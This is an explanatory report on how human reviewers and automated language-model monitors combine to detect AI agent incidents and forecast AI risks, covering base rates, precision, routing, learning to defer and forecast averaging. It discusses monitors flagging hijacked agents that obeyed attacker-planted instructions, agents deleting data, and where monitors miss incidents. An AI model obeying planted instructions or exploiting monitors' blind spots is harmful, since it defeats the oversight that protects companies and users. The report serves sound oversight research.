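# Human and Machine Complementarity in Detecting AI Incidents and Predicting AI Risks

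## What is being compared, and how detection is scored

Human–machine complementarity means that people and an automated system, judging the same cases, do better together than either would alone. Researchers have studied it mostly in decisions that people make with AI's help, such as medical diagnosis. It now also matters for overseeing AI, because people and automated systems both look for AI incidents and try to predict AI risks.

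In a typical case, a company lets AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools) work on its code and email, and keeps a transcript of what each agent did. Nobody could read all the transcripts, so an automated monitor, nowadays usually a language model too, reads them and flags the ones that look suspect. One morning it flags forty. A reviewer opens a dozen, dismisses ten as harmless and escalates two. Her manager then asks whether the monitor and reviewer together are any better than the monitor alone, which costs much less. Nobody can answer that question without first deciding what counts as an incident and which mistakes matter most.

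### Incidents, hazards and three different tasks

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The paper defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

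Unlike the OECD, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by human editors, counts "near harm" events as incidents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) give the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which reads as a hazard under the OECD's wording. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition had emerged as of July 2025, and includes near misses in its own working definition. Even with an agreed definition, editors would still have to decide what counts as a single incident. Paeth and colleagues point out that when Dutch families were falsely accused of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, an editor could record that as one incident or as one for every family.

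People and machines apply these definitions in three kinds of work. One is detection, the manager's problem of finding rare incidents in an unsorted stream of mostly harmless records.

Classification comes after somebody has reported an event, and means deciding whether it is an incident, a hazard or neither. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that does this for about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated, and a larger one checks the rest. The methodology gives the yield as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, which is 1% to 3% of events. The share is that high because journalists have already done most of the detecting. In a stream of raw agent transcripts, it may be a hundred times smaller.

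Prediction means estimating the rate or severity of incidents that have not happened yet, as a number or a probability. It cannot be scored until the outcome is known. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) combines detection and prediction in a set of 1,000 action records. The monitor is shown only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must judge where they lead. Three safety classifiers, of a kind that developers train to spot overt harm, averaged between 0.18 and 0.26 on the benchmark's 0-to-1 score. Human annotators averaged 0.91 on a sample of the records, though the researchers had dropped the weakest annotators. A monitor that is good at recognising misconduct may therefore be poor at predicting it, so a result on one task should not be treated as a result on another.

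### Two baselines

A combination shows *augmentation* when it performs better than the human alone. It shows *complementarity* when it performs better than the human alone and better than the machine alone. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, use the second word in the same sense; other researchers call it synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as an inequality. If L stands for the loss (the total penalty for errors over a set of cases whose true answers are known), then complementarity holds when

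L(pair) < min{ L(human), L(machine) }.

Augmentation requires only L(pair) < L(human). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. This result can be accurately reported as a 14-point gain over people alone or a 4-point loss relative to the AI alone. The researchers who ran the experiment used the same design with pictures of birds, again with a 73% accurate AI. There people alone reached 81% and the pair 90%, which is complementarity because the pair beat both people alone and the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) finds that, on average in published experiments, pairs do better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone, as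 with the hotel reviews.

The right baseline depends on what the organisation could do instead. Where law or ethics requires a human decision, the organisation cannot use the machine alone, so it makes sense to measure augmentation. The manager in the example already has a working monitor, so she learns very little from a comparison with an unaided reviewer.

Complementarity by itself is also a weak standard. Ferrario and colleagues observe that a poor reviewer and a poor monitor can satisfy the inequality by performing less badly together than either does alone. They add that the inequality doesn't measure the size of the gain or the resources it required, and that an overall gain can hide a loss in some subgroup of cases. A pairing that lacks complementarity isn't necessarily unreliable, because nothing can outperform a machine that makes no errors.

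### Ways of joining two judgements

Under the simplest rule, a transcript counts as an incident if either the monitor or the reviewer flags it. The opposite rule requires both to flag it. A company is in effect using this second rule if its reviewers read only what the monitor flagged and it acts only on what they confirm.

*Routing* sends each case to one judge. Often the monitor judges the cases where its confidence is high, and people judge the rest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people and models rating factual accuracy, calls this hybridization.

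Under all of these rules, the final verdict is one that the human or the machine had already reached, so a case that both get wrong stays wrong. *Assistance* can avoid this limit because the person sees some of the machine's output before deciding, such as its verdict or only its evidence. For example, a monitor might judge a transcript harmless but still list a deleted folder among the agent's actions, and a reviewer who had missed the deletion might then catch it. Seeing the output might also lead the person to abandon a correct judgement. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected in 2024, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the experiments provide much more evidence about assistance than about the other rules.

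Numerical forecasts can also be averaged. Suppose an expert predicts 40 incidents next year and a model predicts 60. If 52 occur, the average of 50 is closer than either forecast. If 80 occur, the average is closer than the expert's forecast but not as close as the model's, because both forecasts were too low.

### The measures

*Sensitivity* is the share of real incidents that somebody or something catches. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that get a flag. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real incidents, and the *base rate* is the share of all cases that are. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

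precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

When b is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so most flags are false even at a low false-positive rate. If 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts show incidents, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate flags 90 of the incidents and about 5,000 harmless transcripts, so about 1.8% of its flags are real.

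If reviewers then read every flag, with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, they confirm 72 of the 90 real incidents and wrongly confirm 100 of the harmless cases. Precision rises from 1.8% to 42%, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 72%. The table compares this with the alternatives, assuming that the monitor and the reviewers err independently.

| Arrangement | Incidents caught, of 100 | False flags | Precision | Transcripts people read |
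|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | none |
| Reviewers alone | 80 | 20,000 | 0.4% | 1,000,000 |
| Both must agree | 72 | 100 | 42% | 5,090 |
| Either may flag | 98 | 24,900 | 0.4% | 995,000 |

Whether the pair is better depends on the cost of a miss. Compared with the monitor alone, the agreement rule spares the company 4,900 false alarms and loses it 18 real incidents. That is a good trade only if one missed incident costs less than about 272 false alarms. Letting either party flag rescues 8 incidents that the monitor missed, at the price of some 19,900 more false alarms, and pays only if a miss costs more than about 2,490 of them. Between those two figures the monitor alone is the best of the four. So the same monitor and the same people either show complementarity or fail to, according to the price that somebody puts on a miss. (Reviewers' wages, which this sum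 leaves out, would shrink both of the ranges in which pairing pays.)

The row for reviewers alone is also unrealistic, because at a minute per transcript, one person would need about eight working years to read a million transcripts. If reviewers could read only 5,090 transcripts, drawn at random, they would catch 0.4 incidents on average. Measured against that baseline, almost any monitor would produce very large augmentation.

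It is also not quite fair to credit the reviewers with the whole rise in precision. A monitor usually gives each transcript a score, and the company chooses the cut-off. A stricter cut-off would also have removed false flags without any reviewers. A monitor and reviewer pair that catches 72 incidents should therefore be compared with the same monitor alone, tuned to catch 72. If that monitor raised fewer than 100 false flags, the reviewers added nothing. In practice, companies often choose the cut-off based on staffing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which tests a detector of failed agent runs, recommends choosing it by the number of alerts a team can handle. That detector caught 63% of failures at a 10% false-positive rate, which implies a precision of 25% if one run in twenty fails and 6% if one in a hundred does.

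Published tests mostly hide the problem because their test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of systems that read agent transcripts. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. They then ran a publicly released monitor, using an open language model, on transcripts of agents that had encountered instructions planted by an attacker. It flagged 90% of the hijacked runs and 17.3% of the benign ones. The test set had almost six hijacked runs for every benign one, so about 97% of the flags were correct. At an attack rate of 2%, only 9.6% would be correct. Axelsson described this base-rate effect for computer intrusion detection in 2000, but evaluators of agent monitors still leave it out.

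The choice of definition also affects the scores, so two organisations could run identical software and report very different figures. The same collection held 4,987 failed attacks, and the monitor flagged 21% of them. Those flags are false alarms if a team wants to detect only successful hijackings. If the team also wants to detect hazards, the flags are correct, but the other 79% are misses and the monitor's sensitivity drops from 90% to 43%. Counting every failed attack as a hazard is extreme, since the monitor had nothing to detect when an agent simply ignored the planted instruction.

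Precision is the measure that reviewers notice in daily work, because they see how many flags turn out to be real. They never see the 10 incidents that the monitor missed, and the 18 that they dismissed seem harmless to them. An organisation that tracks only its flags will see precision rise from 1.8% to 42% and miss the fall in sensitivity that came with it.

A monitor is well *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often incidents occur. For example, about 70% of the transcripts it rates as 70% likely to be incidents should be incidents. Routing by confidence depends on calibration, and *Human-AI Complementarity* cautions that many AI raters may not be well calibrated. A change in the base rate alone can make a calibrated monitor miscalibrated. Suppose a monitor is calibrated on a test set in which half the transcripts are incidents, and it gives one transcript a 99% chance of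 being an incident. In a stream where only one transcript in 10,000 is an incident, the correct probability for that transcript is about 1%.

### What accumulates

The result can change as an organisation continues monitoring, partly because labelled cases accumulate and models improve. Developers can train or tune the monitor on reviewers' verdicts, but most of these verdicts concern cases the monitor flagged, so they provide little information about the cases it misses. A new model version can improve the monitor immediately, without any new cases from the organisation's own stream.

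Human practice is the third, and its effect on the pair is harder to predict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the raters got better as they worked. Showing them the evidence the AI had gathered then no longer helped significantly, and the leading forms of assistance began to do harm, which is why the study calls complementarity a "moving target". If a company repeats its comparison a year later with a newer model and a more experienced reviewer, it cannot tell from the pair's score which of them made the difference unless it also scored each of them alone both times.

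## The theory of when a combination beats its better member

Two judges who always err on the same cases gain nothing from dividing the work between them. Their separate accuracies don't show whether their errors coincide, so the theory starts with a table that does. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of colorectal lesions. Each doctor gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw an AI tool's answer and made a final decision. The table uses only the doctors' unaided diagnoses.

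| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist right | 6,637 (62.7%) | 1,494 (14.1%) |
| Endoscopist wrong | 1,078 (10.2%) | 1,371 (13.0%) |

The endoscopists were right in 76.9% of cases and the AI in 72.9%. The *complementarity region*, the share of cases that the machine gets wrong and the human gets right, was 14.1%. A perfect router would send exactly those cases to the endoscopists and leave the rest to the AI, so it would be right in 72.9% + 14.1% = 87.0% of cases. No router could do better, because the endoscopists and the AI were both wrong in the other 13.0%.

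A real router has to work out which cases those are. On a yes-or-no question it can see that the two parties disagree, but not who is right. If it picks the right party in a share p of the disagreements, then

accuracy = (share both get right) + p × (share where they disagree).

A router beats the better party only if p, the share of disagreements it settles correctly, exceeds the share that the better party wins. The endoscopists won 58% of their disagreements with the AI, so a router with p = 58% would only match them. At p = 60% it would reach 77.3%, a gain hardly worth the effort. If a monitor wins 95% of its disagreements with a reviewer, the reviewer still knows some things that the monitor misses, but a router has to settle more than 95% of the disagreements correctly to improve on the monitor alone.

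When incidents are rare, a router can easily use people to remove false alarms, but it needs information beyond the monitor's flags to use them to catch what the monitor missed. In the earlier example of a million transcripts with 100 incidents, the complementarity region contains about 4,900 harmless transcripts that the monitor flagged and a reviewer would have dismissed, and 8 incidents that the monitor missed and a reviewer would have caught. The 4,900 are easy to find because they are all among the roughly 5,090 flagged transcripts, while the 8 are somewhere among the 995,000 that were not flagged.

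### Different kinds of case

The kind of case may be a clue to which party will do better. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) suppose that cases fall into types and that the human and the algorithm each have an average loss on each type. They also assume that the pair's loss on a type is a weighted average of the two parties' losses.

Under these assumptions, complementarity is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type, if neither party's loss varies from type to type, or if the pair gives the human the same weight on every type. Donahue and colleagues illustrate the remaining cases with doctors and an algorithm grading the severity of a disease. The patient records are of two equally common types. In every row, the doctors alone are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm alone by 0.5.

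| | Doctors' loss (type 1, type 2) | Algorithm's loss | Weight on doctors | Pair's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair relies on the wrong party | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Pair relies on the right party | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same weights, larger differences | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

Only the last pair beats the algorithm. The exact condition, where H and A are the average losses of the human and the algorithm (with A the smaller) and w is the weight on the human, is

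(H − A) × E[w] < Cov(w, dA − dH).

Here dA and dH are the amounts by which each party's loss on a type differs from its own average. The left side is the added loss from using the weaker party at all, and the right side is the reduction in loss from using it on the types that suit it. In the last row the added loss is 0.125 and the reduction is 0.175, so the pair beats the algorithm by 0.05. In the middle row the reduction is only 0.1.

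The combination can help even when the human and the algorithm find the same type hard. In another of the paper's examples, both do worse on type 1 than on type 2, but the pair still reaches 0.45 because the human is almost perfect on type 2 and the algorithm isn't.

On this model, a pair that beats both its members cannot also improve on the unaided human for every type of case. If it did, the algorithm would have to be better than the human on every type, and then the algorithm alone would do at least as well as the pair. A manager who finds that the monitor improves her reviewers' verdicts on every kind of transcript therefore has reason to ask what the reviewers are contributing, even though the result might look like proof of a good partnership.

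### Why confidence is not enough

An organisation seldom knows in advance which types of case favour the human and which favour the machine. It can't rely on their stated confidence instead, even if both are perfectly calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* for yes-or-no questions scored by the share of right answers. Any fixed rule that turns the two parties' probabilities into a verdict will be less accurate than the worse party on some set of cases, unless it essentially always follows the same party. This includes averaging the probabilities and following whoever is more confident.

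Two invented companies show how this can happen. At each company, a reviewer and a monitor rate how likely each of the same 200 transcripts is to be an incident. Both are calibrated, because each rates 100 transcripts at 90%, of which 90 are incidents, and the other 100 at 20%, of which 20 are incidents.

| Reviewer | Monitor | Transcripts | Incidents at company A | Incidents at company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
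| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 90% | 20% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20% | 90% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20% | 20% | 90 | 20 | 10 |

At both companies, the reviewer and the monitor are each right 85% of the time on their own. Following the more confident party means treating every disagreement as an incident, because a 90% rating is further from 50% than a 20% rating is. This rule is right 80% of the time at company A and 90% at company B. Requiring both to flag a transcript is right 90% of the time at A and 80% at B. The ratings are identical at the two companies, including the number of transcripts in each row, so a manager can't tell from them which rule to use. She needs the true answers for the 20 transcripts on which the reviewer and monitor disagree.

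The one exception is that it is safe to follow a calibrated party when it is completely certain, because nothing the other party knows could change a probability of 0 or 1. A confidence of 95% isn't enough. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. For example, a reviewer might dismiss a flag for deleting customer data when she can see that the agent deleted a test file it had created itself.

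The theorem concerns what confidence-based rules can guarantee and doesn't show that they usually fail. How many real pairs resemble company A is an empirical question. Peng and colleagues also explain why combining predictions works so well elsewhere. Either the errors are independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, where a majority of independent jurors who are each right more than half the time beats any one of them, or somebody has data on how the parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth. Nobody can guarantee that a reviewer and a monitor err independently, although the previous section's table assumed it, so combining them reliably depends on having that data.

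### Learning to defer

Methods that use such data to decide who should judge a case are called *learning to defer*. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed it as an improvement on rejection learning, in which a model passes on a case when its own confidence is too low. Rejection learning is the right policy only if the person who receives those cases is equally reliable on all of them. In their example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, so rejection learning would send these to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide these cases despite its low confidence.

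Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best possible rule when every error costs the same. The system should defer case x to the expert when

Pr(expert is right | x) ≥ Pr(the model's most likely answer is right | x).

They add that a developer can include a charge for the expert's time. To estimate the left side, the developer needs past cases with both the expert's verdict and the true answer, and incident monitoring rarely supplies both. If the developer treats the expert's verdict as the true answer, she is right by definition on every transcript, and the rule sends her all of them unless it includes a charge for her time. If the developer has her verdicts only on flagged transcripts, it cannot estimate how she would do on the others.

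Mozannar and Sontag show that building the most accurate monitor first and working out when to defer to the expert afterwards can lead to more errors than necessary. In their example the cases form two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained on all the cases fits neither group. If it learned only the smaller group, it would score much worse on its own, but the pair would make as few errors as possible. The problem is most serious when the model is small or data are scarce, so it may matter less for a monitor built on a large language model. Even so, a company can't choose the best monitor for its reviewers by comparing monitors' solo scores.

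*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the method to experts who vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends it to experts who receive advice.

### When a person decides last

Most experiments, and presumably most companies, use assistance instead of routing. Campagner and colleagues work out what complementarity requires in that arrangement. Suppose first that the person never departs from an answer on which both agree. The pair then beats the machine if and only if the person overrules it correctly more often than incorrectly, which they call Human Correction. Likewise, the pair beats the person if and only if the machine's advice corrects more of the person's wrong answers than it spoils right ones, which they call Algorithmic Correction.

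People sometimes abandon an answer they share with the machine. In the colorectal experiment, the doctors switched from a shared wrong answer to the right one 245 times, which no router could have done, and from a shared right answer to a wrong one 173 times. A more general theorem by Campagner and colleagues includes these cases. This accounting doesn't predict which pairs will succeed, but an organisation can count every term in it as long as it records the person's first answer.

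They applied the conditions to seven clinical datasets. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their counts using the test for routers given above.

| Task | AI | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Disagreements won by the better party | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 52% | 86% |
| Colorectal lesions | real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 69% |
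| Ulcerative colitis | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 55% | 58% |
| Bowel inflammation | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 57% | 56% |
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 56% | 49% |
| Gut bleeding | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 68% | 52% |
| Heart tracings | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 55% |

The top three pairs achieved complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine advantage suppresses the human correction the pair needs.

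Their own counts don't fit that description very well. In the four failures, clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, so they didn't defer to it much. The problem was that they also kept 59% to 84% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. The colorectal doctors gave way much more readily. They abandoned 36% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, but also 77% of their wrong ones, and the net effect was positive.

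The absence of Human Correction from all four failures is also unsurprising. Campagner and colleagues prove that when the AI is more accurate than the person and the person respects agreement, Human Correction and complementarity are the same condition, so the absence of one can't explain the absence of the other. All four failures also used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may have given clinicians no clue they could recognise. Seven datasets are not enough to separate the effect of simulated mistakes from the effect of a strong machine.

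A stronger machine makes complementarity harder, however people react to it, because they must settle a larger share of their disagreements with it correctly to improve on its accuracy. For gut bleeding, the AI was right in 68% of the disagreements, so the clinicians had to settle more than 68% of them correctly to add anything.

### Averaging forecasts

When a human and a machine forecast a number and err in opposite directions, their errors offset each other, so the average can be closer to the truth than either forecast. Donahue and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the pair's loss lies between the two members' losses. Averaging with fixed weights can therefore beat the better member here, although it never can in their model.

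Suppose that two forecasts are unbiased, that their errors have standard deviations s1 and s2 (with s1 the smaller), and that the errors have correlation r. If the weaker forecast gets weight w, the error of the weighted average has variance

(1 − w)²s1² + w²s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2.

This is smallest when

w = (s1² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2),

and the variance is then

s1²s2²(1 − r²) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2).

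The weight w is positive only if r is below s1/s2. So a forecaster who is much worse than the model can still help if her errors differ enough from the model's. The table uses s1 = 1 and s2 = 1.5, so the threshold is 0.67, and compares each average with the better forecast alone.

| Error correlation r | Best weight on the weaker forecast | Variance with the best weight | Variance with equal weights |
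|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.35 | 51% lower | 41% lower |
| 0 | 0.31 | 31% lower | 19% lower |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 18% lower | 4% lower |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 4% lower | 19% higher |
| 0.67 | 0 | no change | 31% higher |

With equal weights, the average is worse than the better forecast when r exceeds 0.25. Finding the best weights requires estimating s1, s2 and r from past forecasts with known outcomes, and there may be very few of these for new kinds of AI risk. When r exceeds 0.67, the formula again yields a gain, but only by giving the weaker forecast a negative weight, which few people would risk on a short record. The formula also assumes that neither forecast is biased. If an expert and a model both learned from published incidents, and most incidents go unpublished, both forecasts will be too low and no average of them will correct the error.

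A threshold of the same form appears in classification. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five image-recognition networks label 4,800 distorted pictures, then combined their answers with a statistical model fitted to pictures whose true labels were known. Their standard for complementarity differs from the one used so far in that a human–machine pair had to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. This comparison is useful to a manager because a second monitor will often cost less than a human reviewer.

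Human and machine judgements correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two humans or two machines. Adding a person to a machine could therefore be better than adding another machine, even if the person was less accurate than either. This worked only for a fairly narrow range of accuracy gaps, which would be limited even if the correlation were zero. In the model, a higher correlation between human and machine hurts the pair as long as it stays below the ratio of the weaker party's signal to the stronger's (s1/s2).

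Steyvers and colleagues also found that asking people how confident they were improved the pair's accuracy. On the most distorted pictures, adding a human rating of low, medium or high confidence to the labels raised accuracy from 63.6% to 68.6%. This doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, because the known correct labels supplied the joint data that the theorem assumes is unavailable. The correlation of 0.4 may not carry over to incident monitoring, because these networks learned from photographs, while a language model learns largely from what people have written and may share more of their blind spots.

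Often nobody knows how accurate the machine is, for instance because a new version has just come out. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a forecaster who knows her own record and can easily check how the AI's forecasts relate to hers, but has too few outcomes to judge the AI's accuracy. They ask when she can be sure that using the AI will improve on her forecasts alone. In this report's terms, that is a guarantee of augmentation, since they don't compare the result with the AI alone.

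A human forecaster can use an AI's forecasts to improve her own on average, with a guarantee, if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. She responds only to the difference between the AI's forecast and what she would expect it to be, given her own. Suppose the AI usually predicts 50 incidents when she predicts 40, and this time it predicts 60. She raises her forecast by a small fraction of the extra 10, chosen to reduce her mean squared error at every level of AI accuracy that she considers possible.

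If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is accurate enough, or the forecaster's own forecasts are noisy enough, to compensate. Byun and Wilder regard this as a move towards automation, because the reason for using the AI is then largely that her own forecasts are weak. They found positively correlated errors in real forecasting data. Most of the difficulty comes from not knowing exactly how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth. If she knew, almost any new information in them would help her.

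### Where different errors come from

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces complementarity to two sources. The person and the AI may have different information, as when a radiologist can talk to the patient but the AI has only the scan. Or they may have the same information but differ in what they can do with it. To study differences in information, Hemmer and colleagues had people and a model estimate house prices from the same data, and also gave the people a photograph of the house. For differences in capability, they used image classification. Both experiments produced complementarity. Ferrario and colleagues object that this scheme is too general because it doesn't explain how a pair turns two different answers into one decision. But it does suggest looking for differences in information and capability in a particular job.

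A person reviewing AI transcripts may have less of an information advantage over the monitor than one would expect. By default she reads the same transcript, and if she has forty flags to clear in a morning, she reads less of it. She gains an advantage when she looks elsewhere, for example by checking whether a deleted folder had a backup or asking the engineer whether he had told the agent to delete it. But as Mozannar and Sontag point out, it is hard to know when to defer to an expert without having the expert's extra information, and the transcript may contain no sign that a case is worth checking elsewhere.

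The company could also give the monitor the backup logs and the engineer's instructions. That would probably improve detection and shrink the complementarity region. The company should do it anyway, because complementarity is useful only if it helps find incidents.

The reviewer's advantage in capability is harder to judge. Hemmer and colleagues note that people can learn a task after a few trials, whereas models need a great deal of training data, and that machines are better at noticing small variations in large amounts of material. The machines' strength should favour the monitor on long transcripts. People's ability to learn from a few trials might favour the reviewer on a kind of misconduct nobody has seen before, although a language model can work from a written description of it without further training. A new model version could remove an advantage in capability, but it could not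 supply the engineer's answer, which no monitor can use until somebody asks him and writes it down.

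## How the balance between experts and models shifts as data accumulate

A company that has just deployed its first AI agents has no incidents of its own, so it has to rely on an expert's judgement of how often incidents will happen. Three years later, it may have hundreds of confirmed incidents on record. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly the expert's share of the work should change over that time.

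### Expert opinion as a stand-in for data

Suppose a safety engineer expects 0.02 incidents per system-month, or one for every 50 months that an agent runs. (Ten agents running for one month make ten system-months.) A statistician would treat her opinion as a *prior*, an estimate held before any data arrive, and ask how many months of data it is worth. If it is worth b months, and the company then observes k incidents in n months, the combined estimate is

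[b / (b + n)] × (expert's rate) + [n / (b + n)] × (k / n).

The engineer's own uncertainty determines b. If she gives her estimate a standard deviation of 0.01, then b is 0.02 divided by 0.01², which is 200 months. (This is the standard Bayesian result when incidents occur independently at a constant rate and the prior is a gamma distribution.)

Suppose each agent actually causes 0.05 incidents a month. After 200 agent-months of data, the engineer's opinion has half the weight and the combined estimate is 0.035. After 1,800 agent-months, which 50 agents would accumulate in three years, her opinion has a tenth of the weight and the estimate is 0.047.

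The expert's weight never reaches zero. If she has judged her own uncertainty correctly, including her opinion always reduces the expected squared error compared with using the record alone. The reduction is b/(b + n), which is half at 200 months and a tenth at 1,800. If she were overconfident, her opinion would get too much weight. Had she given a standard deviation of 0.005, for example, her opinion would count as 800 months of data and still have 31% of the weight after 1,800 months.

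### When a trained model overtakes the expert

Judging individual cases is different, because a model trained on a handful of examples may be much worse than a person. Suppose an expert misjudges 20% of cases, and a model trained on n labelled incidents has an error rate of

0.12 + 40/n.

The 0.12 is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and 40/n is the extra error from having limited data. With 250 labelled incidents, the model's error is 0.28. With 500, the *crossover*, it equals the expert's error of 0.20. With 2,000, it is 0.14.

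The crossover is very sensitive to the expert's skill. It would come at 1,000 labels if her error were 0.16, and never if her error were 0.12 or lower. Her skill may also change. The raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* improved with practice, but people who depend on a machine may get worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of experienced endoscopists working without AI after they had got used to having it. They found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. Critics pointed out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and only 19 endoscopists took part, so this is weak evidence of lost skill.

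Even an accurate learning curve can be misleading about how soon the crossover will come, because n is the number of labelled incidents, not transcripts. In the earlier example, reviewers confirmed 72 of the 100 incidents in a million transcripts. At that rate, a company needs about 7 million transcripts to collect 500 correctly labelled incidents. By then, it would also have collected nearly 700 harmless transcripts that reviewers had wrongly labelled as incidents.

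Labels also expire. Incidents caused by last year's agents may be a poor guide to those caused by this year's, which use different tools and fail in different ways. If a company confirms 20 incidents a month and each label stays useful for 18 months, it never has more than 360 useful labels. The model's error therefore levels off at 0.23, and the crossover never happens.

If labels stayed useful for three years, the model would overtake the expert after 25 months and would eventually have 720 useful labels. If the company then replaced its agents and half of those labels stopped applying, the model would have 360 left and would fall behind the expert again. This assumes the expert's error stays at 0.20, although some of her experience would also be out of date. She would probably need fewer new examples than the model to catch up. Margondai and colleagues list learning from few examples among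 the advantages people still have over AI.

A monitor built on a pretrained language model does not have to follow this curve. The model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so given only a written definition of an incident, the monitor might start with an error of 0.18, lower than the expert's, before the company has labelled anything. Replacing the model with a better version might then immediately cut the error to 0.15.

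Margondai and colleagues find that AI models have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one to two years. On a set of graduate-level science questions written in 2023, for example, specialists scored 65% and the best model 39%, and models passed the specialists about a year later. Those questions have definite answers and come with all the information needed to solve them. In incident review, there is often no definite answer and some of the needed information is missing, so models may not replace experts as quickly.

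The company still needs many labels, but now mostly to test whether the new version is better. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 known incidents, the standard error of its sensitivity is 3 percentage points, so a test of that size could not reliably distinguish it from a monitor that catches 93%.

The point at which a model becomes as accurate as an expert is a poor guide to when to stop using the expert. On yes-or-no questions, this is when the two together can most easily outperform either alone, because each is right in half of the cases where they disagree.

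### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and a statistical formula predicted the same outcomes. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

In *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. In a 1996 count of the same studies, Grove and Meehl found that 64 favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinicians. They suspected that the 8 were due partly to chance and partly to clinicians having information that the formula lacked.

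These studies compare the human alone with the machine alone, so they cannot show whether the two together would have done better than either. Meehl did describe a case in which the combination should do better. A formula predicts with 90% confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he goes every week. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to have learned about them, but a person understands how one affects a trip to the cinema.

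But people often see broken legs where there are none. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who were free to override a formula made more bad changes than good ones, which means that what the previous section calls Human Correction was missing.

The formulas in these studies were often very simple, which helped when data were scarce. When a regression estimates k weights from n cases, its expected squared error on new cases exceeds the best achievable by roughly k/n of the unexplained variance. Giving every predictor the same weight also adds error, but the amount doesn't depend on n. With five predictors, if equal weights add 5% of the unexplained variance, the regression is worse until it has about 100 cases.

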